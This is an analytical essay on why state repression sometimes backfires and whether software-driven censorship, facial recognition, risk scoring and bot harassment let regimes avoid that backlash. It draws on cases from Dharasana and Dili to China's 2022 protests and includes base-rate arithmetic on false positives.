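# How automation changes the backfire of state repression

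## How repression backfires

Political repression is the use of force, threats or restrictions by people in power, usually a government, to stop others from opposing them. It works mainly through deterrence, by making people expect punishment if they dissent. But when police or soldiers beat or kill peaceful opponents, outrage sometimes turns more people against the government than the violence frightens away. Protest researchers call this backfire.

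Most of what researchers know about backfire comes from cases of open violence, such as massacres, beatings in front of cameras and the murder of a well-known critic. Governments now also use software to censor, watch and select targets on a scale that officials and informers never managed, and these methods seldom kill anyone. Researchers disagree about whether they keep regimes in power better than open violence does, and much of the disagreement is about what has to happen for repression to backfire.

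### The idea and its names

Scholars disagree about how much to count as repression. Most follow the political scientist Christian Davenport, who defines it as actual or threatened physical sanctions that a state uses within its own territory to punish its challengers and deter their actions or beliefs. In *Nonviolent Strategy and Repression Management*, the sociologists Smithey and Kurtz find this too narrow. They place repression on a spectrum that runs from overt violence (beatings, torture, the shooting of unarmed demonstrators) through pepper spray, surveillance, harassment and smears to self-censorship by dissidents. Their definition suits the study of software better because it covers deleted posts, which Davenport's does not.

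Repression backfires when it leaves its target stronger or the regime weaker than before. Hess and Martin (2006), in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, use the word more loosely, for the outrage and mobilization that follow when the public hears of an act and thinks it unjust. The choice of definition affects which cases count, because outrage can be widespread without strengthening the target or weakening the regime.

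The idea that repression can backfire is older than the term "backfire". Richard Gregg, an American supporter of organized labour, watched strikes fail in the 1920s and went to India to study Gandhi's campaigns. In *The Power of Nonviolence* (1934), he argued that a victim who does not hit back throws the attacker off balance morally, much as a jiu-jitsu fighter turns an opponent's own force against him. He called this "moral jiu-jitsu". Gene Sharp, the best-known theorist of nonviolent action, shifted the focus from the attacker's conscience to politics. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he described a "political jiu-jitsu" in which repression leads people who share the victims' grievance to join in, outsiders to sympathize, and some on the attacking side to change their minds. Sharp thought this depended on protesters staying nonviolent under attack, and he did not expect it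 in every campaign.

In *Foreword*, his preface to a collection edited by Kurtz and Smithey, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin (2018) recalls asking why many massacres, including some in Indonesia, produced no jiu-jitsu effect. He concluded that perpetrators work hard to limit outrage and often succeed. He and David Hess adopted the word "backfire" partly to extend the idea beyond violence. One of their cases is the 1972 arrest of John Richardson, a Californian doctor who treated cancer patients with laetrile, a substance in apricot kernels. The arrest involved no reported violence, yet by 1977 the committee formed to defend him had 30,000 members in 500 chapters. Kurtz and Smithey use the term "paradox of repression", which gave their collection its title. Martin regards it as nearly the same concept as Sharp's jiu-jitsu, with less insistence on an organized nonviolent campaign.

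### Five steps

Hess and Martin name two conditions for backfire. An audience must think the act unjust, and the news must reach audiences large enough that the authorities have to reckon with their anger. The sociologist Nepstad (2022), in *Nonviolent Struggle in Repressive Times*, adds that resisters must also defeat the state's propaganda about what happened. Sharp was more interested in what comes later, when anger turns into numbers and the regime's own people start to doubt. Put in order, these ideas give a process of five steps:

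1. People learn of the act.
2. They judge it unjust.
3. They blame the regime for it.
4. They come to believe that others will act too.
5. Police, soldiers, officials or other members of the elite waver.

None of these writers presents the steps as a sequence, and in real events they overlap. The order is still useful because repression can fail to backfire at any step.

The beatings at the Dharasana salt works in 1930 show all five, though the last only faintly. The British rulers of India held a monopoly on salt and taxed it. Gandhi led a 24-day march to the sea to break the salt laws, and after the British arrested him, his followers tried to enter the salt works. Indian police under British command beat them to the ground with steel-tipped clubs. The marchers did not raise an arm to protect themselves, and new columns kept walking forward over several days.

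The outside world learned of it chiefly through Webb Miller of the United Press news agency. The government was censoring the press, and Miller discovered that one of his cables had never left the country. It went out only after he threatened to fly to Persia and file from there. His story then ran in 1,350 newspapers. Readers could easily take the second step because the marchers had plainly done nothing violent. Officials denied any brutality and alleged that the injured were faking, but independent accounts contradicted them. Readers could have blamed only the Indian constables who swung the clubs. But the constables acted on British orders in defence of a British tax, and Hess and Martin describe a turn against British policy in the United States and in Britain itself. They admit that no opinion polls existed to measure it.

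The fourth step is the hardest to observe because it happens in people's heads. Someone who is furious but expects to protest alone will usually stay home. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political views out of fear. Where it is common, a country full of angry people can look content. Thomas Weber, the historian of the Salt March, talked to Indians old enough to remember 1930, and they consistently told him that the country's mood had gone from pessimism to revolution. By official counts, the government jailed more than 60,000 people for civil disobedience during the campaign. Nobody can say how much of this came from the beatings and how much from the march before them.

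Gregg's theory did badly on the fifth step. He expected the police at Dharasana to soften, but Weber found in the archives that the lack of resistance enraged some of them, and they hit harder. The wavering was higher up. Lord Irwin, the viceroy, had written to his father that he was anxious to avoid arresting Gandhi but could not allow a legend that the government was afraid to touch him. However, he wrote that letter before the beatings, and Britain held India for another 17 years. Egypt in 2011 is a clearer example. In *Rethinking Repression*, Smithey and Kurtz describe how the army declined to shoot at demonstrators and eventually withdrew its support from President Mubarak. Researchers call such refusals and changes of side defection.

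### Moral shock and martyrs

The sociologist James Jasper uses the term "moral shock" for an event or image that offends people's sense of right so deeply that it moves them to act, even if they are strangers to a movement. Theories in which protesters weigh risks against benefits have trouble explaining why repression can draw more people into protest, since greater risk should keep them away. Moral shock adds a motive that the risk does not cancel. A 1996 study of the American peace movement for Central America, which Hess and Martin cite, found that moral outrage was a key factor in recruitment. Sources of that outrage included refugees' stories and the murder of religious figures such as Archbishop Oscar Romero of El Salvador.

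Public outrage at repression is not proportional to the harm done. In 2011 a campus police officer at the University of California, Davis, pepper-sprayed seated students at close range. Nobody died, but the video spread widely, and Smithey and Kurtz (2018) count the petition and further protests that followed as a case of backfire. Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, by contrast, caused little outrage, though the victims offered little resistance.

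A martyr is a victim whose suffering becomes a public symbol and draws others into the cause. Victims are more likely to become martyrs when the public knows their names and faces rather than only a casualty figure, when they are clearly innocent, and when others are ready to tell their story, often for years. Czech dissidents in 1989 were still commemorating Jan Palach, a student who had burned himself to death two decades earlier in response to the Soviet-led invasion of his country.

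The public can see a victim as innocent despite past wrongdoing. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the police pointed to Floyd's time in prison for robbery and drug possession. This did not work, Nepstad argues, because the video showed a man who threatened nobody, said he could not breathe and cried out for his mother. In Baltimore, where Freddie Gray died after an arrest, the police said that he had carried an illegal knife and run from them. Activists answered that both the knife and running were legal. They also released a bystander's video of officers holding him down while he screamed.

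A movement that gains a martyr still needs an organization, however. Nigeria executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa on trumped-up charges, and he had everything on the list above. Nepstad nonetheless counts his Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People among the movements that repression stopped by removing the leader.

### How the powerful keep outrage down

In *When Repression Backfires*, Martin (2026) describes five methods perpetrators use to reduce outrage. They cover up the act. They devalue the victims to make the act seem deserved. They reinterpret the event by lying, minimizing, blaming someone else or framing it from their own point of view. They use official channels, such as inquiries and trials, to give an appearance of justice. They intimidate the people involved or reward them for going along.

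His main illustration is Dili, the capital of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops opened fire on a funeral procession for Sebastião Gomes, a young man who had been killed. The procession was also a protest. An independent investigation later put the dead at 271. In Hess and Martin's accounts, the same methods failed in Dili but succeeded in Kenya in the 1950s, where Britain fought the Mau Mau rebellion among the Kikuyu people.

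| Method | Dili, 1991: outrage spread | Kenya, 1950s: little outrage in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Cover-up | Phone links went dead, and Australian customs searched the filmmaker Max Stahl, who had sent his tapes out by another route | The British destroyed records on a massive scale |
| Devaluation | The armed forces chief called the protesters "scum", which meant little to foreigners | Officials painted the rebels as savages |
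| Reinterpretation | Officials blamed armed protesters and gave a death toll of 19, then 50; the video contradicted them | The British presented their actions as necessary defence |
| Official channels | Two inquiries led to some dismissals and a few prison terms, and did little to calm opinion abroad | Laws justified much of the repression |
| Intimidation and rewards | Troops arrested, beat and killed more East Timorese, but could not reach audiences abroad | Kikuyu who backed the British gained opportunities |

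In Kenya the British detained tens or hundreds of thousands of people, tortured detainees systematically and hanged more than a thousand. Hess and Martin think a key difference is that the Mau Mau also used brutal methods, though on a much smaller scale than the British. In Dili, by contrast, the East Timorese resistance benefited from its shift a few years earlier from guerrilla war to peaceful urban protest, and from the presence of Western journalists in the cemetery.

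The methods act on different steps, and cover-up blocks the first. Devaluation and reinterpretation influence whether people judge the act unjust and whom they blame. An inquiry that convicts a few soldiers shifts blame to the lower ranks, and it takes long enough for tempers to cool. Intimidation works on the fourth step, since people who see others keep quiet have less reason to expect anyone to join them. Opponents can counter each method by exposing the act, vouching for the victim, insisting on the injustice, organizing instead of waiting for the inquiry, and refusing to be frightened or bought.

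Martin infers from all this concealment that open cruelty does not reliably keep people afraid, since rulers would otherwise have no need to hide it and might as well boast. The argument is good but limited, because some rulers do make a public example of their opponents, and Martin concedes in the 2018 preface that little public information exists on whether authorities plan with backfire in mind. Smithey and Kurtz believe that some authorities now do, and call such tactics smart repression.

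### Backfire is not the rule

In the spring of 1989, students occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing courted the police, and some officers joined their protests or let them push through barricades. According to Nepstad, the Communist Party saw that it could not rely on the police and brought in Mongolian troops, who had heard nothing about the movement and spoke a different dialect, so the students could not appeal to them. The troops attacked in June, and the movement ended. News of the attack spread around the world, and many people were appalled and blamed the Chinese government. Inside China, the backfire process failed at the last two steps, because people had no reason to think that others would come out again and the soldiers obeyed. The backlash hurt other communist governments instead. According to Smithey and Kurtz, Mikhail Gorbachev saw the worldwide reaction and decided not to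 use force to prop up the regimes of Eastern Europe when they faced uprisings a few months later.

One old explanation is that the amount of violence determines whether repression backfires, with moderate repression provoking people and very heavy repression crushing them. Tiananmen fits this explanation, but East Timor fits less well, because some earlier massacres there were worse than the one in Dili and had almost no effect abroad. The Dili massacre differed in who saw it and in what sort of protest the troops were shooting at.

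Davenport calls the wider problem the punishment puzzle. Governments predictably use force when threatened, but the effect on their challengers is unpredictable. In a 2012 review, which Smithey and Kurtz quote, Davenport and Inman reported that researchers had found repression to have "every single influence" on dissent, including none. A study of the West Bank between 1976 and 1985 found that most kinds of Israeli repression preceded a rise in Palestinian collective action, while other researchers have found that protest shrank as repression grew. The findings conflict partly because dissent is hard to measure. Dissidents under attack change tactics, so a scholar who counts marches will miss the boycott that replaced them. The effect can also reverse over time, with fear outweighing anger in the first weeks but not later.

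*Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) analyses governments' extreme violence against unarmed protests around the world from 1989 to 2011. Movements that were organized before the violence were more likely to grow afterwards and to see members of the security forces defect, but organization made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among campaigns already under way, those with their own media, such as a newspaper or website, did better both at home and abroad. Nepstad reports from this work that even when the movement was well organized and did not answer with violence, the state's attack backfired only 43% of the time.

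Butcher told the University of Otago (2014) that all 14 movements that used new media, such as an online presence, managed to mobilize after repression. The sample is small, and movements able to run a website in those years probably had other strengths. The data stop in 2011, so they cannot show whether the advantage lasted as governments learned to filter and monitor the same channels.

In Bolivia, police and soldiers killed 101 people during President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada's second term, the 14 months to October 2003, yet the government gave way to protesters in the deadliest disputes, including one over the privatization of gas. Bjork-James's *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?* uses Bolivia's experience to question whether backfire requires nonviolent discipline. It examines movements that use unarmed militancy, meaning combative tactics that do less damage than armed violence. If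 such movements can benefit from backfire, Sharp overstated the importance of nonviolent discipline. But a strong movement may both draw gunfire and win for other reasons, so its success does not prove that the repression backfired.

*After the Massacre* (2006) examines 31 brutal acts of repression, and its findings are also fairly encouraging for dissidents. News of the killing usually spread far enough, and enough leaders usually remained, to make a protest in response possible. But a protest doesn't necessarily weaken the regime, and the study could only include massacres that somebody recorded.

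The record of repression is biased toward cases that backfired. People remember Dharasana and Dili because the repression there backfired. When a cover-up works, the case drops out of the record, and Martin refers to "untold numbers" of cases with no backfire. Statistical collections reduce this bias but don't remove it. The main database of resistance campaigns lists movements that had grown large enough to count as campaigns, so it may omit a shooting that permanently disperses a small, unorganized protest. Sutton and his co-authors found a selection effect of this general kind in those data. The 43% therefore describes the movements best placed to benefit, and the rate for all violence against unarmed people is almost certainly lower.

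### What software now does

Automated repression is repression in which software does work that officials, informers or police once did. Much of it is also quiet repression, meaning that it is hard to see and not meant to kill, though a government can repress quietly without any machines. Software now does four main jobs:

- Filtering: programs scan posts, images and searches and block, delete or bury the ones that touch on forbidden subjects.
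- Identifying: facial recognition and phone data put names to people in a crowd. Nepstad reports that the authorities in Hong Kong used face recognition on demonstrators, who responded with masks and umbrellas until the government banned masks.
- Ranking by risk: systems combine records about a person's movements, contacts and past conduct into a score or a flag, and police use it to decide whom to watch, question or detain.
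- Harassing: automated accounts send a chosen critic threats and abuse, or spread smears about them, in volumes that would once have taken a roomful of paid staff.

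## The case that quiet repression avoids backfire

Software that does these four jobs seldom leaves a body or a picture of a beating, so some researchers conclude that it lets a government suppress its opponents without risking backfire, an idea older than most of the software.

### Smart repression

In *"Smart" Repression*, Smithey and Kurtz define smart repression as tactics that authorities deliberately design to demobilize a movement while reducing or eliminating backfire. The term comes from "smart" bombs, which military experts describe as more politically acceptable because they do less collateral damage.

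Smithey and Kurtz cite one case in which officials put such a calculation in writing. In 2002 the White House produced a manual for staff who prepared President George W. Bush's public appearances, and the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a heavily redacted copy. The manual called for squads of supporters to surround protesters and drown them out. Staff had to avoid physical contact and, before acting, decide whether intervening would bring worse publicity than leaving the protesters alone.

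In December 2011, the Russian authorities discouraged protest without any contact with protesters, by requiring schools to hold exams on three days when young people might otherwise have joined protests for fair elections. Students who marched risked a failing grade, and teachers risked a reprimand. Few people will protest over an exam timetable, and the order reached families through their own schools, which made it harder to blame the Kremlin, although the tactic was still fairly obvious.

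Smithey and Kurtz's spectrum of repression, which they call a continuum of demobilization, has six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Overt violence | Executions, shootings, beatings, torture, arrests |
| Less-lethal methods | Pepper spray, tasers, acoustic devices |
| Intimidation | Indirect threats, harassment, surveillance |
| Manipulation | Censorship, disinformation, co-opting leaders, draining a group's money |
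| Soft repression | Ridicule, stigma, defamation, arranged counter-protests |
| Hegemony | Self-censorship, and a public so used to the regime's view of things that opposition hardly occurs to it |

They expect outrage and mobilization to become less likely with each step down the table. They offer this as a starting point without testing it, and are unsure whether the lower categories should always count as repression.

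Automated repression spans several categories of the continuum. Surveillance and harassment count as intimidation, filtering as manipulation, and automated smears as soft repression. But arrests are in the most violent category, alongside executions, so when police use a face-recognition match to arrest someone, the arrest belongs there too.

The size of each act may matter as well as the type. Eric Nelson argues in a 2013 article on subverting social movements, which Smithey and Kurtz draw on heavily, that many small injuries demoralize a population more efficiently, and at less risk, than one massive blow. His example is the Middle East before 2011, where dictators had people arrested, beaten, fired or barred from school one at a time. Some of these acts were brutal, but their small scale kept them from causing a crisis. The method worked for decades, but several of those dictators then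 fell to mass uprisings within about a year.

### Earl's three dimensions

A single continuum combines how violent repression is with how visible it is, though the two can vary separately. Torture in a cell is extremely violent but almost invisible, while pepper spray on a campus lawn is much milder and anyone there can film it. In *Tanks, tear gas, and taxes* (2003), the sociologist Jennifer Earl instead sorted repression by who carries it out, what kind of act it is, and whether others can observe it. Smithey and Kurtz concentrate on the last two.

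The torture of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib in Iraq shows why observability should be treated as a separate dimension. The scandal began in 2004, when photographs appeared. Martin notes that while torture stays secret, its perpetrators have little need to devalue their victims or rely on official inquiries, and that these methods appear once it is exposed.

Earl's first dimension, the type of actor, also matters for automated repression because the repressor may be a ministry, a police contractor, a social media company or a crowd of anonymous accounts. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism* (Earl, Maher and Pan, 2022) adapts her scheme to digital methods, distinguishing types of actor, overt from covert acts, and coercion from channelling. Coercion punishes or blocks people, while channelling steers them somewhere else. In an interview with *Scientific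 American*, *Russia Is Using 'Digital Repression' to Suppress Dissent* (2022), Earl gave the example of Chinese social media being flooded with pro-regime stories and cheerful items about local events. Users who scroll past these posts see no error message or deleted page to resent.

### The argument, premise by premise

In its strongest form, the case for quiet repression has three premises and a conclusion:

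1. Repression backfires only if people can see an act, think it unjust and know whom to blame.
2. Automated repression is harder to see than open violence, milder, and harder to attribute to anyone.
3. Automated repression still deters people from dissent.
4. Automated repression therefore costs a regime less than open violence does.

The first premise restates the early steps of the backfire process, and researchers on both sides largely accept it. Some evidence comes from Chinese protesters who posted about their own protests. According to *Exposing State Repression*, 26.4% of those who mentioned repression also called for others to mobilize, compared with 8.6% of those who did not. Protesters who dare to write about repression may have been bolder to begin with, so the gap does not prove that repression prompted the calls. But if censors remove posts about police abuse, they will also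 remove many calls to action.

*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a formal model. Activists decide whether to organize. If they do, the regime either gives in or represses them, and it can hide the repression at a cost. The public sees any concessions and any unconcealed repression, then decides whether to protest. A protest succeeds only if the activists have organized.

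In the model, open repression shocks people and is also a sign that there is an organized opposition they could join. When the regime hides its repression, the public can't tell whether a quiet month means that nobody has organized or that the police have crushed everyone who did. Concealment therefore blocks both the first step of backfire and the fourth, the belief that others will act.

The model also predicts that when repression becomes easier to hide, as software plausibly makes it, the regime will hide more of the repression it would have carried out anyway. It will also repress more often, because repression has become more worthwhile overall. Suppose a regime openly represses 60 of every 100 challenges. If hiding becomes easy, it might repress 80 and hide 50 of them. Outside observers would then count 30 acts instead of 60 and might conclude that the regime had become more tolerant.

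These numbers are invented, but the pattern has some support. Titova and colleagues find that revealed and concealed repression moved in opposite directions under Brazil's military regime, which told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". They also estimate that total repression in Russia stayed close to its maximum from 2020 to 2025 while the visible part grew. The Russian result rests on opinion surveys, and Russians have reason to be careful with pollsters. It also fits poorly with the case for quiet repression, because it suggests that a government with plenty of surveillance technology became more open about its repression.

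### Which steps each method blocks

The second premise holds for different reasons for each of software's four jobs.

Filtering blocks the first step, since people can't be angry about an arrest they never hear of. It also blocks the fourth, because an angry person who sees no other angry posts has little reason to think anyone else would protest.

If police can identify people in a crowd, they don't have to confront it. They can let a march finish and arrest the organizers at home days later, with few witnesses, which weakens the first step. Charging them with fraud or disorderly conduct weakens the second step, because it looks more like ordinary law enforcement than beating them with batons does. Governments sometimes punish dissidents for invented nonpolitical crimes even when they could have charged them with real political ones.

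Ranking people by risk allows police to make pre-emptive arrests, detaining people they expect to join a protest before it begins. If the arrests work, the crowd never forms, so nobody sees that others are willing to act (the fourth step) and no soldier has to decide whether to fire (the fifth). Ranking can also make it unclear who is to blame (the third step), because the police can blame the software and the company that built it can blame the police.

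*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) offers some support for this last point. It compares six AI systems that police, soldiers and other officials use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Where several bodies shared a system, responsibility spread among them and became harder to enforce. But this finding concerns formal accountability, and someone who can't find out which office flagged him may simply blame the government.

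Harassment interferes with the second and third steps. Smears make the critic seem to deserve the abuse, and anonymous accounts make it unclear who is responsible. Even if the target is sure that the state is behind the harassment, this is difficult to prove to strangers.

### Deterrence that nobody sees

The third premise has good support where the threat is violent. *Political Control* (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent 2022) describes an experiment in Zimbabwe in which dissidents prompted to feel afraid became less willing to oppose the regime because they grew more pessimistic about success. Unpredictable repression can also keep people obedient. Neither finding shows that people fear a filter or a camera in the same way.

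Quiet repression may also depend on fear left by earlier violence. Mahon and Walker (2024), in *Russia's Digital Repression Landscape*, find covert physical coercion remarkably effective in Russia and attribute this to the collective memory of the Soviet era. If they are right, a government without such a history might frighten fewer people with the same software.

A deeper difficulty is that people can't be deterred by repression they don't know about, so the more completely a regime hides it, the less fear it should produce. In 2022, Russian police reportedly stopped people in Moscow and made them show their phone messages. Earl thought the checks were mostly a performance meant to let people know that someone was watching, since the state has more efficient ways to read messages.

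Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that deterrence needs only a general belief that the state is watching, whereas moral shock usually needs a particular event with a victim. A regime can publicize its cameras without ever producing an incident that shocks people. Some methods don't rely on fear. A blocked post stays unread and a detained organizer misses the march, whether or not anyone else learns what happened.

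### Fewer staff and closer targeting

The most influential statement of this view is *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright. Feldstein's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019) had already called the new tools a "game-changer" for authoritarian control, citing facial-recognition deals in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The 2020 essay adds an account of why rulers want these tools.

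Rulers want quiet methods of repression because mass protest has become more dangerous to dictatorships. Protests brought down about 16% of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and 10 of the 44 (about 23%) that fell between 2000 and 2017. Rulers who fear protests more than coups have a strong reason to avoid anything that makes protests larger.

Watching a population used to take enormous numbers of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989 and at least half a million informants, in a country of about 16 million. By some accounts there was one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could match this. The ratio was 1 to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and 1 to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré. With software, a small group of trained officials can monitor messages and movements across a whole country. They also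 intrude less, since nobody has to steam open letters or recruit a neighbour. People who assume that the state is watching change their behaviour without the police touching them.

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues illustrate the effect with Cambodia, where thousands protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government used force, but it also restricted internet access, set up a Cyber War Team to monitor critics online and gave itself broad power over telecommunications companies. Antigovernment protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues attribute only part of the decline to the digital measures, and a single case where the government used both force and software can't show how much each contributed.

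Their own data also complicate the idea that quiet methods replace violent ones, since dictatorships that increase digital repression tend to increase torture and killing as well. They argue that software helps police target people more precisely. Police who know exactly whom they want have less need for mass round-ups and beatings, which anger bystanders and drive members of the elite to defect. This claim is narrower than the one the continuum suggests, because it implies that fewer bystanders will be harmed, while the people targeted may suffer as much as ever.

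Earl is now more sceptical than her typology might suggest. After reviewing 192 studies of digital repression with Maher and Pan, she told Scientific American that the results are "a gamble" for whoever attempts it, and that it often backfires and increases protest. Hassan and colleagues similarly report that societies often push back against every form of political control, including nonviolent ones. They also cite evidence that political killings have been declining for decades, which would fit a general move toward quieter methods, though critics dispute the data. If Titova and colleagues are right about concealment, some of the apparent decline may also come from killings being better hidden.

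### Pepper spray and Occupy

In this argument, it is easy to assume that nonlethal repression won't cause outrage, and less-lethal weapons are a good test of that assumption. The US Department of Defense defines them as weapons designed to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries. Contractors have developed weapons such as a fluid too slippery to walk on and a device that causes pain with electromagnetic energy. Smithey and Kurtz suggest that these weapons appeal to security forces because they spare the user the trauma of killing and look better in the news.

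In the autumn of 2011 American police used pepper spray against the Occupy movement, which had set up camps to protest against economic inequality. On 24 September a New York police official sprayed women whom officers had already penned in, and videos spread widely. On 18 November an officer in Davis sprayed seated students, injuring 11 people. He became an internet meme and lost his job. The television commentator Keith Olbermann compared New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, to George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama.

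Smithey and Kurtz count the use of pepper spray, tear gas and night raids against Occupy as a failure of less-lethal methods. Pepper spray is mild compared with the shootings in Dili, but the first three steps of backfire still happened. People saw the act on video, the students were sitting down, and a man in uniform was holding the can. This case and the nonviolent arrest of the laetrile doctor are problems for any version of the argument that relies on mildness alone. The argument is stronger if it relies on repression being hard to see and hard to blame on anyone, since a risk score has no visible person applying it.

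It is less clear whether the spraying backfired, unless outrage alone counts as backfire. Police had cleared Occupy's main camp, in Manhattan's Zuccotti Park, three days before the Davis incident, and the movement never got its camps back. According to press reports, the FBI advised cities to evict protesters when reporters were least likely to be there.

Defenders of quiet repression can also reply that milder force is less likely to create a martyr. In 1983 Benigno Aquino, the main rival of the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, flew home and was shot dead on arrival. The murder enraged the opposition and, in Martin's account, laid the basis for the uprising that removed Marcos three years later. When students are pepper-sprayed and recover, there is no funeral to attend or death to commemorate.

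The reply is sound for any single act, but it doesn't account for the number of acts. If a quiet method is ten times less likely than a violent one to create a martyr, and the government uses it on a hundred times as many people, it should expect ten times as many martyrs. Governments are more likely to expand repression in this way when the method is cheap.

### What would have to be true

Whether quiet repression really costs a regime less depends on several factual claims:

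- Most people don't notice censorship, or don't mind it when they do.
- People resent a machine that watches them less than a human who does, which the political scientist Xu Xu has tested in an experiment in China.
- Those who suffer automated repression don't blame the regime for it, even when they can't name the official responsible.
- Surveillance and pre-emptive arrests prevent protests that would otherwise have happened, an effect that the study *AI-tocracy* looks for in Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition software.
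- Harassment silences critics without winning them sympathy.
- Software either reduces the total amount of violence or confines it to fewer people, and the regimes that rely on it last longer as a result. Talgatova (2026), reviewing research on information control, concludes that its long-term effects on public opinion and regime stability remain unsettled.

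## The case that automation creates its own backlash

The case for quiet repression rests on the assumption that the software picks out the right people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that it can't do this when a government uses it to search a whole population for likely opponents. They argue that it will flag large numbers of harmless people, whose anger will create new opposition.

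### The calibration dilemma

Somebody has to decide how high a person's risk score must be before the police act. Lowering the threshold catches more of the government's real opponents but also flags more harmless people as threats, and raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think better engineering cannot remove it.

They also expect rulers to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials in China, whose careers depend on keeping order, apply controls too broadly. People complain, and the central government abruptly loosens the controls and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Controls tighten again at the next politically sensitive moment.

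Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim is narrower than their essay's title suggests. They accept that AI can recognize a known person in a controlled setting, filter predictable content and sort leads for human staff. Their argument is about using it to search for "risky" people among millions whom the police have no particular reason to suspect. For the dilemma to hurt a regime in that kind of search, the system must make many mistakes, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and those mistakes must provoke a reaction that damages the regime.

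### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a city of a million people has 100 real opponents of the government, and the system flags 99% of opponents and clears 99% of everyone else. It will flag 99 opponents and 9,999 other people, so about 1% of the 10,098 people on the list are opponents.

In general, if a fraction *p* of the population are opponents, and the system flags a fraction *s* of them and a fraction *f* of everyone else, the share of flags that are correct is

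*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When opponents are rare and the system catches nearly all of them, most flags are correct only if the share of non-opponents it wrongly flags (*f*) is smaller than the share of people who are opponents (*p*). In the example, *f* is 1 in 100 and *p* is 1 in 10,000, so most flags are wrong.

Secret police without computers face the same problem, but their informers mostly report people who have already said or done something suspicious. Software makes it easy to check everyone, including the majority who have given no grounds for suspicion.

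Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in writing that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic, because the formula has three inputs and a government can improve any of them.

| Who the system searches | Opponents flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, 10 opponents (their own example) | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A million people, 100 opponents | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
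| The same million, but the system clears 99.99% of harmless people | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 known protesters, 500 still active, original system | 495 | 95 | 84% |

In the third row, a better model cuts false positives by a factor of a hundred. Half the people it flags are still harmless, but police forces routinely work with worse leads.

Raising the threshold on the original system would not achieve this without missing more opponents, so the improvement has to come from better information, such as a second check. If the police run all 10,098 flags through another system that is also right 99% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, 98 opponents and 100 harmless people remain. In practice, the two systems will often make the same mistakes. Someone who lives beside the square where people protest will appear in the phone records and on the cameras for the same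 innocent reason.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also give reasons to doubt that accuracy will rise that far, and these are stronger than the arithmetic. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, as the masked protesters in Hong Kong did. If opponents learn to leave their phones at home and the system finds only half of them, it still flags the same 9,999 harmless people. The data are also bad. Officials under orders to deliver stability suppress alerts, officials under orders to be vigilant inflate them, and vendors exaggerate how well their products work. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, similarly describe AI as a workaround for a security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has never unified, and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. These are good reasons to expect modest accuracy, but they are claims about practice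 rather than mathematical limits, so evidence could overturn them.

The last row of the table is the more serious problem for the argument. A government that already has a list of past protesters doesn't need a better model, because a mediocre one works well on a group in which 1 person in 20 is active. But police who search only the list will miss anyone who has never protested before, and most of the people who mattered in China's 2022 protests were protesting for the first time.

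### What a wrong flag costs

If the police arrest 9,999 harmless people in a city of a million, nearly everyone will know one of them, whereas residents may hardly notice if the police phone that many people and tell them to behave.

After the White Paper protests of November 2022, when people across China held up blank sheets of paper to oppose covid lockdowns, the police gave a warning to most of the people they traced. In Yang (2022), *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones*, Lokman Tsui of the Citizen Lab in Toronto explains that the police could simply ask phone companies which phones had connected to which tower. He says this method is imprecise and makes errors, but would be good enough if the aim is to intimidate people rather than convict them. A lawyer helping the protesters told Yang that the police had summoned people who had only stopped briefly at the scene.

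Whether such errors matter depends on how many of the wrongly warned people turn against the government. Suppose that in the imaginary city a warning stops all 99 real opponents whom the system flagged, but 1% of the 9,999 harmless people become opponents out of anger. The city then loses 99 opponents and gains about 100, and the sweep backfires if the rate is any higher. Nobody has measured the real rate, which is surely higher for arrests than for phone calls. The calculation also leaves out a benefit to the police, since the call may deter harmless people who might otherwise have protested one day. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch told Yang in 2022 that some people might never demonstrate again while "others may become real activists".

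It also matters who is wrongly flagged. Until 2022 the Chinese police had mostly used their surveillance tools on dissidents, ethnic minorities and migrant workers, according to Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a syndicated New York Times report. Many other people supported the system because they thought the innocent had nothing to hide. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI gives autocrats total control, but they count the tracking and risk scoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang among the uses that work as intended. A government can set a very low threshold for flagging a minority with few sympathizers and a high one for the urban middle class. Anastasopoulos and Lian mostly write as if a country had one threshold, which makes the dilemma look harder to escape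 than it is.

### Machines as reviewers

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that having people check alerts for false positives defeats the purpose of automation, because alerts pile up and the software loses the speed and scale that made it attractive. If an officer needs half an hour for each alert, checking a single sweep of the imaginary city would take about 5,000 hours. A weekly sweep that produced a new list each time would occupy about 130 officers all year.

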